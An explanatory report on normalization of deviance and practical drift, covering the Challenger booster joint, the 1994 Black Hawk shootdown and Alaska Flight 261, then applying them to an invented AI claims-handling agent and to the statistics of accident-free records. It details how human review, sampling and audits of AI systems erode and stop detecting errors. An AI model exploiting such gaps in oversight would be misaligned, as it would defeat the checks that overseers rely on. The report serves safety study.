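# Normalization of deviance and practical drift in long-running AI deployments

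## What is normalization of deviance?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization comes to accept as normal a condition that its own standard once classed as a warning or a violation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Safety researchers have since applied it to aviation, medicine and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In AI, the concern is that people may relax their checks on a system after it has run for a long time without a serious accident. A company might begin by having people review everything the system produces, and a year later have fewer reviewers, who check a tenth of the output and no longer report the odd results they see. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that each generation of AI systems released without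 catastrophe widens what developers treat as safe for the next. The paper draws an analogy with past disasters and does not measure the effect, so its argument depends heavily on what went wrong in those disasters, especially *Challenger*.

In AI work, "drift" can also mean model drift, a fall in a model's accuracy because its input data have changed, as when a fraud detector trained on last year's frauds misses this year's. Engineers can measure model drift by comparing the model's outputs with the right answers. Organizational drift is a change in the people and procedures around the model, and it can go on while accuracy holds steady or even improves.

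In this report, a check is any step that can catch an AI system's error before it does harm, such as a human review, an approval prompt, an alert or an audit. An anomaly is an observed behaviour that the design or the standard did not allow for. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps without a human directing each one. Production pressure means demands for speed, output or savings that compete with safety work. Theories closely related to Vaughan's include Scott Snook's "practical drift" and the accident models of Jens Rasmussen and Sidney Dekker, which deal with how daily work moves away from the written rules.

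### The booster joint

The space shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, each made of stacked steel cases filled with propellant. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the management of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Where two cases met, the rim of one fit into a groove in the other, and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. Putty separated the rings from the burning fuel. The designers intended the pressure at ignition to compress the air behind the putty, which would push the primary O-ring tightly into the gap. The secondary ring was a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in June 1986 that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

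In 1977, before any shuttle had flown, Thiokol pressurized a case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint bent open where the analysis had predicted it would close. Thiokol did not think this "joint rotation" would matter much, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed. In a report that October, he called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". Ray then wrote two memos, in January 1978 and January 1979, which his branch chief signed. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo, and the design stayed the same.

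In November 1980 NASA listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", its label for a part that has a backup but whose total failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor passed 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Two years later, after more tests, Marshall removed the R, so the joint no longer counted as having a backup. NASA's rules required most shuttle systems to survive a failure, so the joint now needed a waiver, and a headquarters official signed one in March 1983, about a week before the next flight. Managers at both organizations still believed that the backup would work in nearly all circumstances.

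By then, inspectors had already found erosion in a primary O-ring. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they saw that hot gas had eroded the ring by 0.053 inch. Nobody raised the erosion at the top-level review before the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

### Five steps, repeated

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) follows the process through two periods, 1981–84 and 1985. The same sequence recurs: a signal of potential danger appears, an official act acknowledges the risk, engineers review the evidence, a second official act accepts the risk, and the shuttle launches. The problem was in the review, where engineers compared new damage with what the previous round had accepted and no longer with the original design expectation.

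The Commission's records show this happening. In February 1984, flight 41-B came back with erosion in two joints. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began to track the problem. For the review of the next flight, 41-C, Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inch missing still held pressure, a margin of about 5 percent. On March 30 NASA's top-level review approved 41-C, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", and it left a week later. Some erosion was now allowed, although any erosion had counted as a departure from the design before 41-B.

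Flight 51-C launched in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Soot blew past primary rings in both boosters, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, demanded a full history of the erosion. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made the leak more likely, that the next flight might behave the same way, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The 18-page project-level briefing was cut to one page for the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature. It justified the risk partly by citing the 1984 review for flight 41-C, which had already accepted it.

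In June 1985, workers took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown that April, and found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The secondary ring had eroded too. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which in principle stops flights until engineers resolve the problem or show that it will not recur. The review blamed a leak test run at too low a pressure, which could let the putty hide a bad ring, and NASA adopted a higher test pressure for the nozzle joints. Mulloy then waived the constraint for every later flight, six in a row before *Challenger*'s last. At the hearings, the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to him that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the joints between the cases was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the old leak test explained the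 failure.

The leak test itself caused damage, because air forced through the joint left holes in the putty that focused hot gas on the rings. When NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle ring damage rose from 12 to 56 percent. At 200 pounds it reached 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure because it assured them that the ring could seal.

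In a chapter of *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, published by NASA (2006), Vaughan argues that so many warnings failed to alarm competent engineers because the signals did not look then as they look now. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one without, so a fix seemed to have worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them again. One example is the cold of January 1985, which Thiokol described in its briefing as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. By the end, the signals were routine. Rings came back damaged or heated from all but one of the 1985 flights, and damage that regular began to look like normal operation.

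### The eve of the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for the planned launch time in Florida was about 26°F, far colder than for any earlier flight. That evening, in a telephone conference of 34 people in three places, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold, hard rubber would move too slowly into the gap it had to seal. Thiokol's bench tests from the year before supported him. At 100°F a squeezed ring kept contact with the metal as the gap opened; at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds; at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

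That number was the temperature of flight 51-C, the one with the soot and the heated secondary ring. Even the engineers who wanted to stop the launch set their limit at the coldest temperature already flown, although the original design would have counted that flight as a failure of the seal. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, appealed to an older standard. As he told the Presidential Commission, he understood that the motor was qualified only between 40 and 90°F, and he asked how anyone could accept a launch below that. Mulloy replied that the limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F.

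Marshall's managers strongly challenged Thiokol's recommendation during the conference. Someone pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had leaked at 75°F, suggesting that cold was not the only cause. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he could not. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion the night before a launch.

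Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case against launching again. Then Jerald Mason, the senior vice president present, asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend launching. At earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready. This time, Lund testified later, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and they could not.

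The flight records contained evidence that might have settled the argument. The managers compared temperatures only for flights with ring damage and saw no pattern. The Commission later plotted every flight, which neither NASA nor Thiokol had done, and found heat damage on three of the twenty launches at 66°F or above, compared with all four launches at 63°F or below.

*Challenger* lifted off the next morning. A joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight. All seven people aboard died.

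### Three causes

In Vaughan's account, the group of engineers and managers who worked on the joint developed their own norm of acceptable risk by analysing each piece of damage, agreeing that it was tolerable and seeing the shuttle return. In a passage from the book quoted in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, Vaughan calls this process "insufficient to explain" the outcome by itself, and adds two conditions that kept the group's norm in place.

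One is the culture of production. In her NASA chapter, Vaughan argues that decisions in the White House and Congress left the agency short of money for the goals it had taken on, and that its engineering culture absorbed new demands for efficiency, punctuality and obedience to procedure. NASA did halt flights for problems that plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but the schedule left no time for a long investigation of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Following procedure also reassured people, who believed that by obeying every rule they had done everything possible for safety.

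The other is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from those who need it, without anyone hiding it. Senior officials depended on the project groups for engineering analysis, and the groups passed up their conclusion that the risk was acceptable. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, told the Commission that the booster project no longer classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly. New cases therefore never entered the log that would have brought them to his office. NASA's internal safety staff had lost people, and they depended on the organization they were supposed to oversee for money and authority. No safety representative heard about the telephone conference.

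Some of the record doesn't fit this idea well. The Commission saw a "propensity" at Marshall to contain serious problems and solve them internally, which is closer to withholding than to an accident of structure. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a briefing that listed every earlier case of erosion in the joints, and the Commission judged it detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the briefing also concluded that it was safe to continue flying, which fits reasonably well with Vaughan's point that hierarchy shapes how people interpret a warning as well as whether they receive it.

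### Amoral calculators

The usual, simpler explanation of such a disaster is that managers knowingly break a rule because they judge that the gain outweighs the risk of harm. Sociologists call this the "amoral calculator" model, and Vaughan started with it. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's report led her to expect managers "who threw caution to the wind", but that she found "something completely different" in the documents at the National Archives.

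Parts of the official findings do suggest a calculated decision. The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they had got away with it before, and it quoted one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette". It also found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan rejects Feynman's comparison. A roulette player knows there is a bullet, whereas engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly, she writes in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

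The best evidence for her reading comes from Boisjoly, who fought hardest against the launch. He told the Commission that bench tests had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal circumstances, with "normal being within the data base we had". He had no schedule to protect, yet he too had accepted erosion within the familiar range.

Other testimony is harder to reconcile with this account. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, had come to feel that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint, but he admitted that he had said so "not to the right people". Ray and other engineers at Marshall had disputed Thiokol's figures for years. Two NASA officials said the 1983 waiver went through so that the next shuttle could fly, though the official who signed it denied this. The new norm was the official judgement, and most of those who had to sign for a launch seem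 to have believed it, but it was never unanimous, because a few people around them still held to the old standard.

The two explanations call for different responses from an organization. If managers made a calculated choice to take the risk, heavier penalties or better managers should change the result. But if the organization's belief about what is safe has shifted, new managers will inherit that belief. NASA had treated foam debris strikes as routine for years before it lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, and Vaughan takes the loss as a sign that belief was the deeper problem.

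### What counts as a case

"Normalization of deviance" is easy to say after any accident, so the term needs conditions that a case can fail. Four follow from Vaughan's account:

1. The organization had a prior standard that classed the condition as a warning or a violation. For the boosters, hot gas was not to reach the rings, and the joint was to have a working backup.
2. It departed from that standard repeatedly. Of the fifteen flights from February 1984 until *Challenger*'s last, twelve came back with damaged or heated rings.
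3. The departures did no immediate harm. All 24 shuttle flights before the accident returned safely.
4. The people who applied the standard changed their judgement of what was acceptable, and their documents or conduct show it. At Marshall, erosion stopped counting as an anomaly.

A single reckless gamble does not meet the second condition. The fourth excludes ordinary rule-breaking, in which people know they are cutting corners. The fourth is also the hardest to establish because it concerns what people believed, and establishing that usually takes an investigation with access to internal documents.

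Meeting all four does not prove that the new judgement was wrong. Organizations should revise standards when they learn something, and some of what Thiokol learned was real. A later test showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal. An engineer who relaxes a limit for good reasons may write nearly the same memo as one who is drifting. One way to tell them apart is to compare the latest exception with the original standard, which the reviews of 1984 and 1985 did not do.

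The first condition is hard to apply to AI. Barkett and colleagues point out that a young technology has no mature standard to measure against, so current industry practice becomes the baseline. An AI developer or user can deviate only from a commitment it has already made, such as a written release criterion, a rule about which actions need human approval, or a stated rate of review. A careless deployment without such a commitment may still be dangerous, but it has no norm to drift from.

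## How does daily practice move away from the written rules?

The engineers in Vaughan's study mostly obeyed NASA's procedures while their idea of an acceptable risk changed. Elsewhere, people depart from the procedure itself by skipping a step or no longer making a call that nobody answers. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk, thought this was normal. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he observed that practically nobody follows rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by working exactly to rule. Even nuclear plant operators repeatedly modify their instructions, and their violations look quite rational given their workload and timing. People usually write an instruction with one task in mind, but the worker following it has several under way at once.

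After an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a rule by following established practice, and their reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 percent of cases. Rasmussen thought this explained little, and he wanted to know why practice tends to move in one direction.

### Three boundaries

Rasmussen pictured an organization's work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the organization fails economically. Past the second, the workload becomes unacceptable to the staff. Past the third, the safety boundary, normal work can produce an accident. Within these boundaries, people have some freedom in how they do the job, and they try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to Brownian motion, the random jitter of molecules in a gas.

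Random variation in daily work would not, by itself, move it in any consistent direction. But managers press for lower costs, which moves the work away from economic failure, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push it the other way, but only while somebody keeps them up.

People feel cost and effort every day, but they mostly can't see the safety boundary, partly because well-designed systems have several overlapping defences. If two people check the same valve, either can skip the check without any visible effect, provided the other still does it. The boundary for each person therefore depends on what the other does, and the other may work in a different department. Rasmussen concluded that overlapping defences are likely to decay when cost pressure dominates, and that this is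 why investigators so often describe an accident as "waiting for its release".

Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traced the conditions for the accident back through several organizations. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability. Managers had also transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where a different berth changed the docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. Each decision saved money or time for the people who made it, but none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that if somebody had prevented the final error, another would probably have triggered the accident later.

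Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going Solid*, added a marginal boundary, a limit that the organization sets for itself inside the safety boundary. In their model, a near miss is an episode in which work crosses the marginal boundary and comes back. They also argued that work far from the safety boundary tends to slide towards the marginal boundary, because staying far away takes too much money or effort to sustain when there are no accidents. Full human review of an AI system's output fits that description fairly well, since the organization pays for it every month but may have no record of the errors it prevents. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the same reasoning to AI and recommends assigning named people to watch for this movement once a system is in operation.

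Rasmussen supported the model with court reports on the accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. He did not compare the organizations involved with others that faced the same pressures and stayed safe, so the cases show that migration can come before an accident but not how often it leads to one.

### Putting numbers on the model

The diagram has no units, and it doesn't specify what to measure. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tried to supply both for running software. When a request to an online service fails, the software can try again, which often helps but adds load. Krasnovsky measured the share of all attempts that were retries, *r*, against a permitted limit, *ρ*. The safety margin is the difference between them, so any change in it has two possible sources:

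change in margin = change in *ρ* − change in *r*

In two of the test runs, the retry share reached 16.67 percent, under a limit of 50 percent. Both runs had the same margin, but the share had been falling in one and rising in the other. When Krasnovsky lowered the limit to 20 percent for the rising run, the software's behaviour stayed the same, but its distance from the limit, if it kept moving in the same direction, fell from 1.394 to 0.193 on the study's scale. An administrator chose the limits, however, and Krasnovsky has not yet shown that crossing one leads to a service failure. The method also leaves out the organizational pressures that cause the movement in Rasmussen's account.

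Simulations can include those pressures, at the price of inventing the numbers. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, extended Rasmussen's model to shipping companies, whose teams work in different places and at different times. Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024), in *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, built a related model of a company that runs a hazardous technology and the regulator that oversees it. It has production pressure and drift but no workload boundary. Its supplement, *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, gives all the equations and 43 parameters. With the published values filled in and time measured in months, the core is short:

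- *G* = 1 − *O* × *I*. The safety gap *G* grows as either the safety of the company's daily operations, *O*, or the safety of the industry's standards, *I*, falls below 1.
- d*L*/d*t* = (*G* − *L*) / 24. The likelihood of a disastrous event, *L*, follows the gap with a delay of about two years.
- d*C*/d*t* = (1 − 0.625 × *T* − *C*) / 24. The capacity to stop such an event from becoming a disaster, *C*, shrinks as the regulator's trust in the company, *T*, rises.
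- *D* = 100 × max(0, *L* − *C*). There is no disaster, *D*, until the likelihood exceeds the capacity. Its size then depends on the difference.

In the early months, failures are common and people learn from them, so failures become rarer. Perceived risk falls, the regulator's trust grows, and the two sides agree to less protection. In the main simulation run, a whistleblower raises the alarm around month 52, with little effect, and the disaster happens around month 63 of 120.

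In the equations, production pressure lowers *O* each month by *F* × *O* / 12, where *F* is the number of common failures a month, because failures reduce output and the company cuts corners to recover it. A quiet period therefore slows this part of the drift, which the story of complacency would not suggest. Quiet years still weaken safety in the model, because the regulator's trust reduces the spare capacity and the industry updates its standards less often, so they go out of date.

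Bhardwaj and Akkermans varied the twelve most influential constants one at a time by 10 percent in each direction, and a disaster followed in all 24 runs. Larger changes could prevent it. When they reduced the normal level of cooperation between regulator and company from 0.5 to 0.3 or below, the ten years passed without a disaster. But they had chosen the original values to make the model reproduce the crash of an Alaska Airlines jet in 2000. The simulation shows that these feedback loops are enough to produce a long quiet period followed by a disaster. It doesn't show how common such loops are, and month 63 is not a forecast.

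### The Black Hawk shootdown

Rasmussen's model represents the organization as a single moving point, whereas Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, focused on what happens when its parts move separately. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about an accident on April 14, 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Both pairs of aircraft belonged to the same operation, which had protected the Kurdish population there for three years, and an Air Force AWACS radar plane was in the air to keep track of them.

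The written rules should have prevented this. They required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered. At the border, each aircraft had to change the identification code it transmitted to friendly radar and switch to the zone's radio frequency. The AWACS crew had to track all aircraft and warn the fighters about friendly traffic.

By 1994 the Army's helicopters regularly flew in before the sweep. Their crews kept using the code meant for Turkey after crossing into Iraq, apparently unaware that it was wrong, and AWACS controllers let them stay on the outside radio frequency. The helicopters flew low and often disappeared from radar behind mountains, and the AWACS crew did not see tracking them as a central part of its job. For three years this did no harm, because helicopters and fighters rarely needed anything from each other.

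That morning, the fighters' radar picked up two slow, low-flying aircraft that did not return the code for the zone. The lead pilot reported them to the AWACS, but nobody there replied that friendly helicopters were in the area. The helicopter crews were on another frequency and could not hear the exchange. Both fighter pilots flew past to look at the aircraft, which were Black Hawks carrying external fuel tanks. They mistook them for Soviet-built Iraqi Hinds and fired on them.

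Snook's term for what had happened over the three years is practical drift, the gradual separation of what people do at work from what the written procedure says. He explained it with two variables. One is how tightly the situation couples the units, meaning how far each depends at that moment on what the others do. The other is whether people act on the written rules or on the needs of their own task. Combining them gives four states, which an organization passes through in order:

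1. **Designed.** Planners write rules for the worst case, in which the units depend heavily on one another.
2. **Engineered.** The organization starts work under those rules. Most days are nothing like the worst case, and the rules seem stricter than the work requires.
3. **Applied.** Each unit adapts its practice to its own task. The adaptations save time and do no harm while the units have little to do with each other, so this state can last for years.
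4. **Failed.** An unusual event suddenly makes the units depend on one another. Each acts on its local practice and expects the others to follow the original rules.

In the fourth state, sensible local practice becomes dangerous because each unit knows about its own shortcuts but relies on the others not to take any. A helicopter crew could reasonably leave its identification code unchanged if the AWACS was tracking it and would tell the fighters. A fighter pilot who believed that no friendly aircraft entered the area before the sweep had good reason to suspect any aircraft already there.

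Snook also had in mind a criticism of earlier work on how disasters "incubate". According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide that applies accident research to AI, critics had complained that this work was useful only in hindsight. Practical drift is more specific because it predicts that failure will occur where units that normally work apart have to coordinate, though Snook derived it from one accident whose outcome he knew.

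### Dekker's drift into failure

Rasmussen wrote of migration towards a boundary. Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist and airline pilot, uses the phrase "drift into failure" for a slow movement towards an accident through many small, locally sensible changes. In his book *Drift into Failure* (2011), he returns several times to the accident that Bhardwaj and Akkermans later simulated.

On January 31, 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. In the tail of the plane, an MD-83, a long screw turned inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabilizer, which controls pitch. The nut's threads had worn away for lack of grease. When the original design entered service in the 1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996 Alaska's interval was about 2,550 hours. The airline had extended it in stages,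 each time by a moderate amount and after the previous interval had caused no known trouble.

Dekker's five features of drift include scarcity and competition, which supply the pressure, as in Rasmussen's model. Practice moves in small steps, and people compare each step with the one before it. Early conditions have large effects later, so a designer's decision about how to classify a part can matter decades afterwards. The technology is also "unruly", meaning it behaves in service in ways that tests did not reveal.

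The fifth feature goes furthest beyond Rasmussen, in whose model the defences decay. Dekker argues that the protective structure (regulators, review boards and internal safety departments) contributes to the drift it should stop. Even when fully staffed and busy, it may make the organization more confident than it should be. Alaska extended its intervals openly, within a maintenance planning system that the regulator accepted. The people in that system relied on much the same service records as the airline, and those records showed no problem. Their acceptance made the longer interval legitimate and the starting point for the next extension.

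### Where the accounts differ

One accident can fit several of the four accounts, but they differ on what changes, and so on what an investigator should expect to find.

| Account | What changes | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | The group's judgement of acceptable risk | People follow procedure, while their documents treat the same condition as less and less serious |
| Snook | The practice of each unit, while the written rule stays the same | Units hold false beliefs about each other's practice, and the accident happens where their work meets |
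| Rasmussen | The position of the whole system relative to the safety boundary | Work moves faster towards the boundary when budgets or staffing tighten, and people use up any extra margin |
| Dekker | The organization together with its safeguards | Each step was small and somebody with authority accepted it |

Krasnovsky's equation helps to distinguish Vaughan's case from Snook's. In Snook's case, the written limit stays in place while practice moves away from it, so an auditor who compares the two will find a difference. In Vaughan's case, the organization also moves the limit. If the limit moves as fast as practice, the margin on paper stays constant and the auditor won't detect the drift.

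The accounts also differ on which remedies should work. Retraining everyone in the written rules should help against practical drift, at least until routine work makes the rules look excessive again. It should do little about the normalization of deviance, because the people involved may already be following the rules. Under Rasmussen's model, an extra safety margin may help less than expected, since people tend to adapt to it. He cites radar and anti-lock car brakes, which let people operate closer to the limit. Dekker's account gives the least definite prediction, because organizations that never have an accident also change in small steps that somebody approves.

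### An invented example: the claims agent

In an invented example, an insurer starts using an AI agent to settle household claims. The agent reads the form, photographs and invoices, and decides how much to pay. Under the launch procedure, a claims handler opens the documents and confirms every decision before the insurer pays. The fraud department relies on this check, so it investigates the claims that handlers refer to it and does no screening of its own.

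In month 3 a storm triples the number of claims. The handlers have agreed with the agent in 98 cases out of 100, so they begin to approve small claims from its summary without opening the documents. The backlog clears in a week, but they keep approving small claims this way. In month 8, after customers complain about slow payment, the claims manager turns on auto-approval for claims under $1,000, with a handler checking one in ten afterwards. The checks find fewer errors than handlers used to make themselves. In month 14 two handlers leave, and the company doesn't replace them because there is less work by now. The manager raises the auto-approval limit to $5,000 and cuts the sample to one in fifty.

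Around month 18 the remaining handlers notice several invoices with dates that do not match the damage. The launch procedure requires them to refer such cases to the fraud department. The first few turn out to be typing errors, and after that the team pays such invoices without referring them. By month 24 handlers see only the claims that the agent marks as unusual. Internal audit compares a sample of the agent's decisions with the correct ones every quarter and reports that accuracy is steady. The payment software still labels every claim "handler reviewed", because nobody has changed the field.

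Then a group of fraudsters submits the same altered builder's invoice under dozens of names, for about $900 each. Each claim looks ordinary, so the agent pays it. The fraud department has seen referrals fall for a year and believes fraud is down. It learns of the scheme when the builder calls to ask why strangers are using the firm's invoice number.

Cost and effort explain the changes in months 3, 8 and 14, as Rasmussen would expect. Only the mismatched dates in month 18 are a clear case of the normalization of deviance, because the launch procedure treated them as a warning sign. The quarterly audit was the protective structure that Dekker describes. Its results were correct, but it checked only the accuracy of single decisions, so it could not reveal a pattern across claims. The loss follows Snook's sequence, since the fraud department went two years without needing to know how the claims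 team worked and then suddenly needed to.

The claims team may have been right to review less. The agent made fewer errors than people had, and checking every small claim by hand may not have been worth the cost. The fraud department could have started its own search for duplicate invoices if the manager had told it about the auto-approval in month 8.

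## How much does a long record without accidents prove?

The claims manager in that example relied on the agent's record, as most organizations do when they decide to check less. A good record is evidence, and statisticians can calculate how strong it is, but for rare, serious failures it is usually weaker than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system performs *n* tasks, and each has the same probability *p* of ending in a serious failure, whatever happened on the others. The probability that all *n* tasks go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were high, a clean record would be unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against high values of *p*. By convention, statisticians find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance, and treat it as the upper limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives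 the exact solution:

- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms of the first line gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

Medical researchers often use the rule of three. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe a hospital that moves low-risk patients to ordinary beds without heart monitors and sees no harm among the first 100. The rule gives an upper limit of 3 percent for the risk of harm, compared with 2.95 percent from the exact formula. They advise using the rule only with at least 30 observations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths from new keyhole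 operations.

An AI agent that has completed 3,000 tasks without a serious failure could therefore have a failure rate of up to 0.1 percent. If its owner then gives it 100,000 tasks a month, it could have up to 100 serious failures a month. At that volume, 3,000 tasks is less than a day's work. To lower the limit to one serious failure a month, the owner would need a record of 300,000 tasks without one, which would take three months at full volume.

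The space shuttle had a far shorter record of 24 safe flights, for which the exact formula gives an upper limit of 11.7 percent, or about one loss in nine flights. In an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. There were too few flights to show which estimate was right. It would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure.

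The upper limit is deliberately pessimistic. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would complete 3,000 tasks without a failure only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably lower. For a single best estimate, Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5*n*), which approximately minimizes the largest expected error. For 3,000 tasks, this gives one failure in 7,500, or about 13 a month at the higher volume.

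Another approach is to start from a prior, an explicit estimate based on what people already know, and update it with the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this, and warns that cautious 95 percent limits can backfire when used in later calculations. Priors meant to express complete ignorance can disagree. Two common ones, applied to the 3,000 clean tasks, give averages of about 33 and 17 failures a month. An owner who knows how often similar agents have failed should base the prior on that.

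### When the record stops applying

All these formulas assume that the tasks in the record resemble the tasks to come, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. These assumptions are often false in AI deployments.

A model update changes the system whose failure rate the owner has been estimating. Suppose an agent has done 100,000 tasks a month for a year without a serious failure, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 400,000. If the developer then replaces the model, the new one starts with no record, and after a first day without a serious failure its upper limit is about 1 in 1,000. The old record is still some evidence if the new model behaves much like the old one, but the owner has to judge how much weight to give it, because the formula doesn't measure how similar the two models are.

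New tasks cause a similar problem even when the model stays the same. Of the 3,000 clean tasks, perhaps only 30 involved moving money. The rule can also be applied to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of different ages. For the 30 payment tasks, the limit is about 10 percent. If the company now lets the agent handle payments all day, that limit applies, even though the limit for all 3,000 tasks is a hundred times lower.

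New users can be a bigger problem, because some of them look for failures. Ordinary customers send an agent a mixture of mostly harmless requests, but a fraudster tries many requests until one works and then repeats it, as with the builder's invoice in the claims example. A failure that happened once in a million ordinary requests could then happen hundreds of times in a week.

A record without accidents also proves less when the tasks aren't independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of input, so 3,000 tasks in 300 batches of ten nearly identical ones are closer to 300 tasks as evidence, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 percent. Failures that come in clusters also leave longer quiet periods between them. An average of 100 failures a month could mean none for most of a year and then more than a thousand in a few days.

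### Fewer checks, cleaner record

The remaining assumption, that somebody would have noticed, is the one that organizational drift affects most directly. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, one in a thousand of them contains an error, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in what they read. There are about 10 errors in all, and what the organization learns about them depends on how much it reviews:

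| Share of outputs reviewed | Errors found, on average | Errors missed, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 8.4 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.4 | 9.6 | 67% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 | 92% |

With a 5 percent sample, the reviewers find no errors in about two months out of three. In those months the record improves from eight known errors to none, though the system is no better than before. Even if errors had tripled to 30 a month when the sample was cut, the reviewers would find only 1.2 on average, and the manager would see a large improvement in the monthly count. If the manager then cuts the sample again, the count will fall further.

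Counting only the outputs that somebody reviewed corrects the arithmetic. A clean sample of 500 gives an upper limit of 0.6 percent for errors that reviewers would catch, and dividing by the catch rate of 0.8 raises it to 0.75 percent. The 10,000 outputs could contain up to 75 errors, whereas a manager who treated them all as clean would calculate a limit of 3. The correction requires a known catch rate and a random sample, so it fails if reviewers see only the cases that the AI system itself marks as unusual.

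Researchers in other fields have had to guard against the same mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a medical trial reports no harm, how thoroughly the investigators looked and how many patients they followed for how long. In an example from *Missing data as data*, 99 percent of a population reporting no burglaries is much better evidence than 10 percent doing so. People can easily count a missing answer as a "no". METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found a small instance of this when it reviewed a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one when summarizing a staff survey (METR, 2026).

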